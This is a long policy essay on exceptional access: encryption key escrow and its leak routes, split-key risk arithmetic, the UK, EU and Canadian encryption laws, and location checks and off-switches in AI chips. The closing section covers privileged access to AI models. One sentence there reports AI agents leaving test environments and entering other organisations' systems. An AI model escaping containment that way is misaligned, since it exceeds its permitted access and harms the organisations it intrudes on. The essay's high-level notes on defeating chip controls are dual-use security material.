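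Blaze's trick kept the intended users out without letting anyone else in, so it was not a leak. NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its objective and pointed out that key escrow was voluntary. That was a weak defence, because criminals could avoid a voluntary scheme without using the trick.

AT&T was the only company that sold a full product based on Clipper, at more than $1,000 a unit, and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, because a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves and customers would not pay for special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. So few people used Clipper that its history is very weak evidence of whether the two agencies could have kept the keys safe.

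### The critics' case

The FBI's director and the British prime minister revived the idea in 2014 and 2015. In response, fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that nobody knew how to build exceptional access on a large scale without serious risks to everyone else. They did not dispute that the police should carry out lawful surveillance.

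One objection is that escrow would undo recent improvements in security. Many services now use forward secrecy, agreeing on a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards, so an intruder who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep a key that still opens them, and a thief who steals it can read as far back as the police can. Services also tend to use one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it, so a custodian who holds that key can forge messages as well as read them.

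Abelson and colleagues also worried about complexity. Telephone companies buy similar equipment from a few suppliers, but hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add access to their apps, and they would have trouble testing a feature meant to work in secret. The keys would be an obvious target for thieves. In 2011 intruders stole the secrets behind the login tokens of the security company RSA, and others later took the personnel records of US government employees from the agency that stored them for the rest of the government.

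Security engineers would normally protect such a valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues thought both were impractical because police demanded rapid access. Most later proposals depend on police being willing to wait, because the holders of a split key must agree before it can be used.

The last difficulty is political. If a British company's app has users in China, the Chinese government may ask for the same access as the British government. Each government that gets access adds custodians, and none of them can vouch for the others.

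The critics are less convincing when they suggest that the police hardly need such access, because their evidence predates phones and messaging services that encrypt almost everything by default. They point out that the FBI warned in 1992 that at most 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible within three years, and that this did not happen. Blaze adds that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

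### The defenders' case

Two senior officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gave the most careful reply to this criticism. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) agreed with much of it. They called a government-controlled key that could unlock anyone's data "a catastrophically dumb solution" and accepted that the police could not expect to get into everything. They wanted an employee of the company to take part in every use of the access, outside experts to review the design, and some form of public audit.

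Levy and Robinson's example was a messaging service that silently adds the police to a chat. The service usually controls the list that tells each phone which devices belong to a conversation, so it could add a police device and stop the target's phone from announcing it. The messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the police device would be able to decrypt them. They compared this with the crocodile clips that investigators once attached to telephone lines, and noted that many early digital exchanges tapped calls through their conference-call function.

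They also argued that if companies provide no access, the police have to hack phones, which requires a stock of undisclosed flaws and encourages a market in them. The leaks of EternalBlue and Coruna support this argument.

Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) reproduces a letter in which a coalition called the silent participant a serious threat to cybersecurity and human rights. In *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, Schneier (2019) wrote that almost every technologist who works on computer security disagreed with the police on the issue.

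The proposal avoids the critics' main objection because it creates no new master key to steal. But an intruder who gained control of the service's device list could add a silent participant, much as the intruders in Athens used the exchange's copying function. An unmodified app would warn the user about the new device. The proposal requires the app to be able to hide it, so the user would lose the best chance of noticing the intruder.

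### Are access keys like signing keys?

Levy and Robinson also point out that customers already trust companies with dangerous secrets, including the keys that sign software. A phone accepts only updates signed by its maker, so anyone with the signing key could make malicious software that the phone would treat as genuine. If a company can guard that key, it seems reasonable to think it could guard an equally powerful access key.

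However, the access key would be used far more often than the key that signs software updates. A phone maker signs a new version of its operating system perhaps a few dozen times a year, whereas the police would want the access key whenever they had a warrant. The United States had 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, or about nine a day, and that figure leaves out seized phones and every other country. A company can keep a rarely used key in a safe and require several people to be present when somebody takes it out, but doing so nine times a day, including nights and weekends, is much harder.

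Handling access requests would also involve more people than signing, which a small team of the company's own engineers can do. The requests would come from thousands of police agencies, and staff would have to decide quickly whether each one was genuine. Forged emergency requests have already fooled Apple and Meta, and a similar forgery could get the company to use the key for someone who had not stolen it.

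Misuse of an access key would also be harder to detect than misuse of an update-signing key. The maker signs an update for all its customers, and any researcher can download and inspect it. If a thief signs malicious software with the key, copies end up on victims' devices, where somebody may find them. An access key is for the police, who have good reason to keep each use secret from the customer, so misuse would look much the same as a normal investigation.

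Signing keys have leaked. Abelson and colleagues mention Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two pieces of malware that relied on keys belonging to legitimate companies. A company can replace a stolen signing key and have devices reject the old one, but replacing a stolen access key doesn't protect data that somebody has already copied, because the old key still decrypts it.

The comparison therefore fits seized phones better than messages. Police can wait two days to unlock a phone in an evidence room while an employee fetches a key from a safe, but to follow a kidnapper's messages as they arrive, they need a system that is always on.

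### Proposals for limiting what a key can do

Researchers have tried to answer the critics with designs that restrict the access technically, so that users need not simply trust the custodians.

**Split keys and public logs.** Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026), in *SELDOM*, combine the two in a network modelled on Tor, which hides who is visiting a website by passing the connection through several relays. Seldom lets the police find out who a user is, but not what the user sent:

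1. The user's computer obtains a certificate for its current internet address.
2. When the user connects to a website, the last relay stores the address in an encrypted form that only a consortium of independent bodies can decrypt together. The relay can tell that the certificate is genuine without seeing the address.
3. Police who notice suspicious traffic ask the consortium to identify the user and give their reasons.
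4. The consortium enters the request in a permanent log and votes on it.
5. The relay hands over the encrypted address only after it receives proof of a logged approval. The consortium then decrypts the address for the police.

The public can see overall activity in the log immediately but the details only after a delay, so that suspects do not learn of an investigation while it is under way. This log is much better than the logs of police licence-plate searches, because the relay releases nothing until the log entry exists. It does not stop a bad request that the consortium approves, although a journalist may find the request later.

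**Costly computation.** In the 1990s cryptographers proposed depositing only part of each key, so that the police would have to search for the rest. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) describes a newer version by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, in which anyone can decrypt a message by solving a puzzle that costs between $1,000 and $1 million in computing, on top of a large initial outlay. The police could afford this for a murder case but not for a whole city. A foreign intelligence service could afford it too, and Wagner and colleagues note that the puzzle leaves no record of who solved it. The price also falls over time, which is how export-grade keys failed. If computing costs halved every two and a half years, a message that cost $1 million to read today would cost $62,500 in ten years.

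**Physical possession.** The software designer Ray Ozzie proposed that each phone encrypt its own master key so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it, and only for police who had seized the phone. The computer scientist Stefan Savage added a delay, so that the police would have to hold the phone for hours or days before it opened. Because such a system requires having the phone in hand, nobody could use it on a million phones at once, or remotely from another country.

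Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler go further with a design in which each phone secretly picks a number of other phones at random as its "delegates", without learning whose they are. To open a seized phone, the police must persuade custodians, such as courts, universities and civil-rights groups, to help identify its delegates. The police must then track down enough of those phones in person and collect a digital signature from each. This would be very hard for a foreign spy, and it is meant to be very hard for the police too, because Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler want each use to be expensive and publicly noticeable. They do not advocate a law requiring such access, and their scheme depends on a secure processor in each phone that nobody can break into.

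**Access that starts with the warrant.** *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), by Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer, addresses messages instead of phones. In their first scheme, a judge approves a warrant and the police activate it by publishing evidence of it, without the target's name, in a public ledger. Each message includes an extra encrypted copy for the police, who can decrypt it if an active warrant covers the sender. Otherwise the copy contains no usable information, so even a thief who steals the police's key gets nothing from it. This scheme works only for messages sent after the warrant takes effect. Their scheme for reaching earlier messages as well needs a form of encryption that nobody knows how to build in a practical way. This supports the critics' view that access to past messages is the most dangerous thing the police ask for.

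| Design | Leak routes it mostly closes | Leak routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Split key | Theft from, or sale by, one custodian | Replacement of the key; improper requests that the custodians approve |
| Public log | Secret misuse by authorised people | Any use that bypasses the log |
| Costly computation | Mass use by anyone without a large budget | Use by a rich state, or by anyone once computing is cheap enough |
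| Physical possession | Takeover from a distance | Use by thieves or border guards who have the phone; discovery of a flaw in its hardware |
| Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer | Secret use, and theft of the police's key to read people not under warrant | Replacement of the software; misuse of messages the police obtained lawfully |

None of these designs stops an intruder from replacing a key, as happened at Juniper. They all rely on the phone or relay running the software its designers wrote. An intruder who can change that software can make it encrypt the extra copy to their own key, then read the copy without sending a request to the honest custodians. Publishing the code and letting owners check that their devices run it would make such a change easier to detect.

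### What splitting a key gains

The number and arrangement of custodians can matter more than how careful each one is. The following example illustrates this with invented percentages.

Suppose that 200 custodians, such as police forces, each hold a complete copy of an access key, and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. That would be an excellent record for an organisation. Over ten years, the chance that no custodian leaks the key is 0.999 raised to the power of 2,000 (200 custodians × 10 years), or about 14%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 86%.

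Suppose three custodians each hold one share, and a thief needs all three. Each custodian has a 5% chance of leaking its share in ten years, about five times the chance for a custodian in the first group. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three leak is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Failures are seldom fully independent. All three custodians may run the same software, believe the same forged court order or answer to the same government. If there is a 1% chance of one event that exposes all three shares, the total becomes:

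1 − (0.99 × 0.999875) ≈ 1.01%

This risk is about 80 times what it would be without a common failure, and almost all of it comes from that failure. Training each custodian's staff better would hardly reduce it, but choosing custodians that use different software and are in different countries might.

If all three shares are required and a custodian loses one, the police are locked out for good. Designers usually prevent this by letting any two of the three shares open the lock. The chance of a leak through separate failures then rises from 0.0125% to about 0.7%, and the total chance of a leak rises to about 1.7%.

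Even so, a split key is far safer than 200 copies, so not all forms of escrow are equally bad. But the benefit lasts only as long as the key stays split. With Clipper, the police would have ended up with the whole unit key on their own equipment. In a system like Seldom, each member can do part of the decryption, so nobody ever holds the complete key. Critics would reply that real systems tend to drift towards the 200 copies, because every police force wants its own immediate access.

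### Leaks make news

Nobody knows what percentage of these systems let access reach the wrong people, and the publicly known cases are a biased sample for estimating this. Journalists report when somebody steals an exploit or takes over a wiretap system, but not when an escrow database goes another year without incident. Apple, for example, keeps keys to most customers' cloud backups so that people who lose a phone can recover their data, and a year without a theft of those keys gets no news coverage.

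Outsiders can't work out how often a typical access system leaks, because governments and companies rarely disclose how many such systems they run. Ten known leaks would be alarming among 20 systems but reassuring among 20,000. The famous cases do prove that each leak route is possible, and they show how the damage happens.

Counting known leaks can also understate how often these systems leak, because some leaks never come to light, a possibility that the CIA's task force acknowledged after Vault 7. The count misses both the systems that stayed secure and the ones that leaked unnoticed, and there is no good way to tell which group is larger.

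The most useful evidence comes from groups examined as a whole, whether or not anything had gone wrong. RAND's 207 exploits and Minnesota's 11,000 police users are two examples. Abelson and colleagues report a third: the NSA tested telephone switches that manufacturers had built to meet wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. This is strong evidence that wiretap functions tend to be insecure, because nobody had picked those switches for having leaked. However, the tests measured weaknesses, not break-ins, and many weak systems may never attract a capable attacker.

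### Laws on encrypted data in December 2026

Governments are deciding on access laws without reliable figures for the risk. In Britain, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that the notice obliges the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice.

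The notice to Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys to a customer's cloud data on the customer's devices. Apple keeps no copy of the keys, so it cannot comply with a warrant for the contents. After receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. The government dropped that first demand later that year under pressure from Washington, then issued another limited to users in Britain, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. Apple challenged the new notice in 2026.

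On 19 November 2026, three judges ruled on a preliminary question in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that they confirmed the notice exists, which officials had refused to do for almost two years. They did not decide whether it is lawful, which the tribunal will consider in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to preserve an ability it has long had, and that officials never get direct access to a company's systems. That may be true, but the government's long refusal to confirm the notice is hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's principle that "transparency is essential".

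In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for police access to data. The Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. It also called for ways to reach encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but did not choose a technical design.

Canada is closest to a new law, Bill C-22, which would let the government require a wide range of online services to build and maintain the means to extract data for the authorities. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026 with an amendment stating that nothing in the bill compels a provider to decrypt users' information, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. A Senate committee then made 11 more amendments. In *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026), Michael Geist,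 a University of Ottawa law professor who remains a critic of the bill, welcomed the committee's tighter definition of a "systemic vulnerability".

That definition matters because a company need not obey a regulation that would force it to introduce such a vulnerability. In April, *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?* (Geist, 2026) quoted a version that covered a weakness creating "a substantial risk" that someone with no right to the data could access it. Applying that definition is close to estimating how likely a leak is, and the law would leave ministers, companies and courts to argue about the answer with very little evidence.

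The Canadian government denies that the bill compels backdoors. Its spokesman told AFP, in Gulf News' *Canada defends data bill amid fears of cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, that companies would send data to the authorities and nobody would enter their systems to extract it. This is a useful safeguard against the police taking data themselves. It offers less protection against hackers, since the Athens exchanges also sent out copies of calls, to numbers the intruders had chosen.

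The Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 to 6. Geist (2026) recounts in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that senators first rejected, by 49 to 13, an amendment stating that the relevant part of the bill could not force providers to weaken end-to-end encryption. One opponent of the amendment argued that it would erode police powers, but also that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch such encryption. Supporters noted that the decryption clause follows CALEA, the American wiretapping law, but Geist replies that CALEA excludes messaging services. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its security.

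The bill returns to the Commons, which is due to debate the Senate's changes in the week after 4 December. HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22* reports that the public safety minister has accepted a ban on forcing companies to install government surveillance tools directly in their systems, and has agreed to consult a technical committee if a company asks. But he rejected a requirement to publish yearly statistics on how often the authorities order companies to disclose customer information, saying the government is already improving its data in other ways. Those statistics would have given researchers part of the total they need to work out how often such access goes wrong, though they would not have counted leaks.

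## Location checks and off-switches in AI chips

The British and Canadian disputes are about access to what people write and store. The United States is close to passing a law on another kind of built-in control that would track the processors used to train and run AI models.

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs, to China. It can refuse a sale to a Chinese company, but it has trouble tracking a chip after a legal sale in Malaysia or Singapore. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that smugglers usually import the chips into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

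The scale of chip smuggling is disputed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the new law, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. According to Infobae, Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant. But The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached the Singaporean company Megaspeed within eight months, after Nvidia put the company on a block list. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which says it follows the law.

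Some researchers also want controls in chips for use in an emergency. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a scenario in which a laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop large numbers of chips quickly, including chips in places they can't inspect.

### Three kinds of control

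People in this debate often use "backdoor" or "kill switch" for controls that work quite differently:

- With a location report, the chip proves roughly where it is and keeps working wherever that may be.
- With a renewable licence, the chip works only while it has a recent permission, and stops by itself when the permission runs out.
- With remote shutdown, the chip works until it receives a command to stop.

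A smuggler can defeat remote shutdown by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Petrie's "off-switch" is instead a licence that the chip needs to run, because disconnecting such a chip only makes it stop sooner. The Chip Security Act, the bill now before Congress, is about chip location.

### How a location check works

The leading method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. According to Transformer, the message comes from a "landmark server", a trusted computer in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. If the message contains a fresh random number, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A satellite receiver wouldn't work for this purpose because GPS signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

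No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so:

greatest possible distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

If the signed reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds allows up to 1,500 km, which is imprecise but still rules out mainland China if the server is in Singapore.

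The real distance is usually much shorter, because light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove any, so relaying messages through a computer in Singapore can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be there.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the method to place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). Given the speed of light, the reply must arrive within about half a millisecond, including the time for signing. The estimate therefore depends on a nearby server, or on measurements from several servers whose circles overlap. Export officers can work with much less precision because they mainly need to know which country a chip is in.

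Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reports that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security.

### What the check misses

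A successful check shows which chip replied and how far away it could have been at that moment, but not what the chip is computing or for whom. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every check.

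A smuggled chip can also stop responding. The authorities then know that a chip is missing and when it last responded, but not where it went. An inspector has to find out whether somebody stole it, unplugged it or threw it away. A location check also can't disable a chip, even one that responds from the wrong country.

The weak point is the secret key inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can respond to location checks in the chip's place while the chip works in China. Doing this for many chips would be laborious if each had its own key, but a flaw that made the keys easy to extract would undermine the whole system.

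### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's proposal is to put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls something simple that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. It does this work only while it has an allowance:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
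3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If it is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A block almost never generates the same number again, so an old signature will not work.

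To unlock a chip with Petrie's design, an attacker has to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the circuits they control, and repeat this for every chip, whereas most security systems fail if an attacker finds one way in. A sudden change in voltage can sometimes make a circuit skip a check, but it would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. Attackers can also edit a chip with a focused beam of ions, though the most common tools are too coarse for the features of the newest chips. Petrie wants the design to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and hopes it would also hinder a state.

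The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The harder problem is time, because new chips take years to design and manufacture. Nobody can add the blocks to a chip already sold, and replacing the chips in use would take even longer. The companies that make the chips would also have to support the design.

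### Stolen keys and withheld licences

A licence system can fail if thieves copy the authoriser's private key, because they can then sign licences for any smuggled chips they hold. The off-switch no longer stops those chips from running, and lawful owners notice nothing because their own licences still arrive.

The other failure hurts the lawful owners. Whoever controls the licence service can stop their chips by withholding licences, without seeing the key. An intruder could do this for ransom, or a government could do it to pressure another country. An accident that stopped the service would have the same effect. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would never work again.

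Petrie recommends keeping several backups of the key and issuing licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, somebody could carry the licences to a data centre on a storage device. However, a longer licence gives a stolen chip more time to run. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that has a power cut during a network failure can't use its remaining allowance to restart.

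With remote shutdown, a stolen key has the opposite effect, since it lets the thief stop lawful chips.

| Control | What a stolen key allows | What control of the service allows |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | Another device can answer for the chip whose key it was | Reading or falsifying location records |
| Renewable licence | Thieves can run smuggled chips | Stopping lawful chips by withholding licences |
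| Remote shutdown | Thieves can stop lawful chips | Stopping lawful chips, or sparing smuggled ones |

A leak from a system that only checks location would therefore do much less harm, at worst, than a leak from either of the other two. It could expose customers or help hide smuggling, but it could not let anyone switch off a hospital's or a bank's computers.

### One key-holder or several

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence. As with the split keys proposed for encrypted data, this makes theft harder. It can also make lawful chips easier to stop, because a key-holder who refuses to sign may be able to block everyone.

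Suppose any k of n key-holders can issue a licence. A thief has to compromise k holders to issue one. To stop the chips, somebody has to persuade or disable n − k + 1 holders, so that fewer than k remain.

| Arrangement | Holders a thief must compromise | Holders whose refusal stops the chips |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Three holders, all must sign | 3 | 1 |
| Three holders, any two must sign | 2 | 2 |
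| Five holders, any three must sign | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of holders, more protection against theft means less protection against refusal. Requiring all three holders to sign protects against theft as well as any of these arrangements, but no better than requiring any three of five, and it lets any one holder stop the chips by refusing to sign. Any three of five therefore seems a better choice for chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Rival governments using the system to enforce a treaty might prefer that each could stop the chips alone, but their companies would then depend on every signatory's goodwill.

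As with any split key, these numbers apply only if the holders are independent. Extra holders also don't help if all the licences pass through one network and that network fails.

### Which older leak routes apply

In Juniper's routers, intruders replaced the public half of a key in the software. Petrie's design largely prevents this after manufacture, because the public key is part of the circuit. An insider could still alter the key or the blocks before the factory makes the chips, so Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. A licence check in firmware, the updatable software built into a chip, would be quicker to introduce but would make the key easier to replace.

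The disadvantage of a key that nobody can replace is that, if thieves steal the private half, the chips will accept the thieves' licences for as long as the chips last. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips.

Buckeye probably got an NSA tool by observing its use and copying it. That route is mostly closed here, because someone who records a licence learns nothing they can reuse. A more serious danger is that someone discovers a weakness. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 may affect these. If they do, someone who knows how to exploit them could calculate the private key from the public key in any chip, without stealing anything.

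Petrie foresaw this kind of problem and proposes mixing several types of block in each chip, some with other algorithms and some with no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who had recorded 100 licences would know at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 for the next licence. That could take up to 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

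These blocks would stay secure after a mathematical breakthrough, but the authoriser would have to keep a database of the secrets of every such block in every chip, which would be an obvious target for thieves. The main design avoids this because the chips contain only a public key, which is useless to a thief without such a breakthrough.

All three controls can be taken over by outsiders or misused by authorised people, but the results differ. Unlike the Athens exchanges, a chip that can only sign a random number has no function for copying data. It also has none for stopping work, so someone who controls the landmark server can do neither. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless argues that location checks would create new vulnerabilities that could compromise the systems the chips power. The risk depends heavily on the software, because a program that only answers a timing message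 gives an attacker little to exploit, while one that also collects performance data and installs updates gives much more.

### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. In Transformer's view, the American tracking bills contributed to the Chinese government's concern. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a backdoor.

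Nvidia has denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in a post that a secret backdoor can never be a good one. The leaks from older systems support him on backdoors, whether or not they are secret. But his argument is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check that can't open or stop the chip, because such a check is not a way into it.

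The Chinese government had some reason to worry about future chips. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed days later that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking. China was also trying to rely less on American chips, so suspicion of Nvidia suited its industrial policy.

Chip companies objected to the Chip Security Act on two grounds, the first being that the technology might not work. In July 2025 trade associations asked Congress to review its feasibility fully before passing any law, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's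 staff had privately assured him they could comply but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm the assurance.

Nvidia's own products have since weakened this objection. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their chips and that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person. It is now hard to argue that the method can't be deployed, though this doesn't prove that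 it can withstand determined smugglers.

The second objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to an American company or government. Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect tracking rules to discourage export deals, and trade groups say Chinese competitors would gain. This objection is harder to dismiss because customers' trust depends on both what the control does now and what they fear it could become. Supporters reply that without tracking, the government would have to restrict sales to whole regions, which would drive customers away faster.

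### What the Chip Security Act requires

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

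Instead of a location check in the chip, the amendment accepts regular inspections, or statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. A data centre with no internet connection could therefore comply. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of an earlier committee version, likewise lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as options. The office expects the work to require ten more government employees and $12 million up to 2031.

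The Act does not require an off-switch, so its supporters' main reply to Nvidia is correct. But it does not forbid kill switches, although supporters say it does. Nothing in the amendment may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) That clause does not ban the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers to enforce export law. Courts would have to decide whether those powers are enough to impose an off-switch.

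The bill's history also gives the critics some support. The original Senate bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had no clause about kill switches. It ordered a study of ways to verify what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include switching them off. The Secretary would then have had to require any additional mechanisms judged appropriate. The kill-switch clause was in a revised version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), by July 2025.

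The 2026 amendment no longer names either of those methods. It still requires a study within two years, repeated annually for three more years, of ways to prevent tampering and of "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A renewable licence would fit that description. The study must cover each method's cost, the new vulnerabilities it might introduce and how easily smugglers could get around it. The Secretary may then require improved mechanisms but does not have to.

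The amendment also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data stays with companies unless they have a problem to report. A government record would help inspectors notice missing chips. It would also be worth stealing, because smugglers could learn which chips the inspectors had lost track of, and a foreign military could learn where its rivals' allies keep their computing power. The military risk is probably smaller than it sounds, since large data centres are hard to hide, but a list of who uses which chips is more sensitive than a list of buildings.

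### The bill's status and Foster's next proposal

The Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final bill. As of 4 December it was not yet law because both houses still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has done so every year for half a century. Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg, was told that the Act had changed little in the negotiations. The questions about kill switches and further studies depend on the final wording, which the negotiators had not yet released.

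Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters reported in May 2025 that his first plan was both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Chip Security Act included only the tracking.

Foster's plan makes it harder to reassure foreign customers that location checks will be used only to check location. It could also make a smuggled chip useless to the buyer, which tracking can't do. Much would depend on details he has not yet announced, including who would sign the licences, how long they would last, and whether a chip would need one only at startup or continually, as in Petrie's design. A chip that checks only at startup would keep working if the licence service failed, but a smuggler could also keep using it by leaving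 it on.

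## Privileged access to AI models and their records

Foster's licences would control the chips that run AI models. The models are easier to control, because most people use the strongest ones over the internet, on computers that the maker owns or rents. The maker can choose who may use which version, record what they ask, and withdraw a model from everybody within hours. Companies and governments use these powers to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and to check how models behave. This creates accounts, tools and stores of data that outsiders would like to obtain.

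### Who holds the access

Developers release some models only to trusted partners. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had a similar tool.

Evaluators often get a version of a model without the safeguards that make the public version refuse harmful requests, because they need to find out the worst the model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard in cybersecurity tests. The testers include private firms and, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. AI agents have also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, so an unintended user could be an AI agent rather than a person.

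Staff at AI companies also read some customers' conversations. Automatic filters flag possible misuse, and a reviewer decides what to do about it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that the company may report these cases to the police.

| Access | Main holders | What a leak would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | Partner organisations, their staff and contractors | Use of the model until the maker cuts it off, and whatever the model has produced by then |
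| Version without safeguards | Outside evaluators, government institutes, the maker's own testers | The same, with fewer refusals to get in an attacker's way |
| Tools for reading flagged conversations | The maker's safety staff | Private conversations, and a list of the users the company suspects |
| Stored records | The maker, its cloud hosts, outside reviewers | Conversations in bulk, and the results of safety tests |
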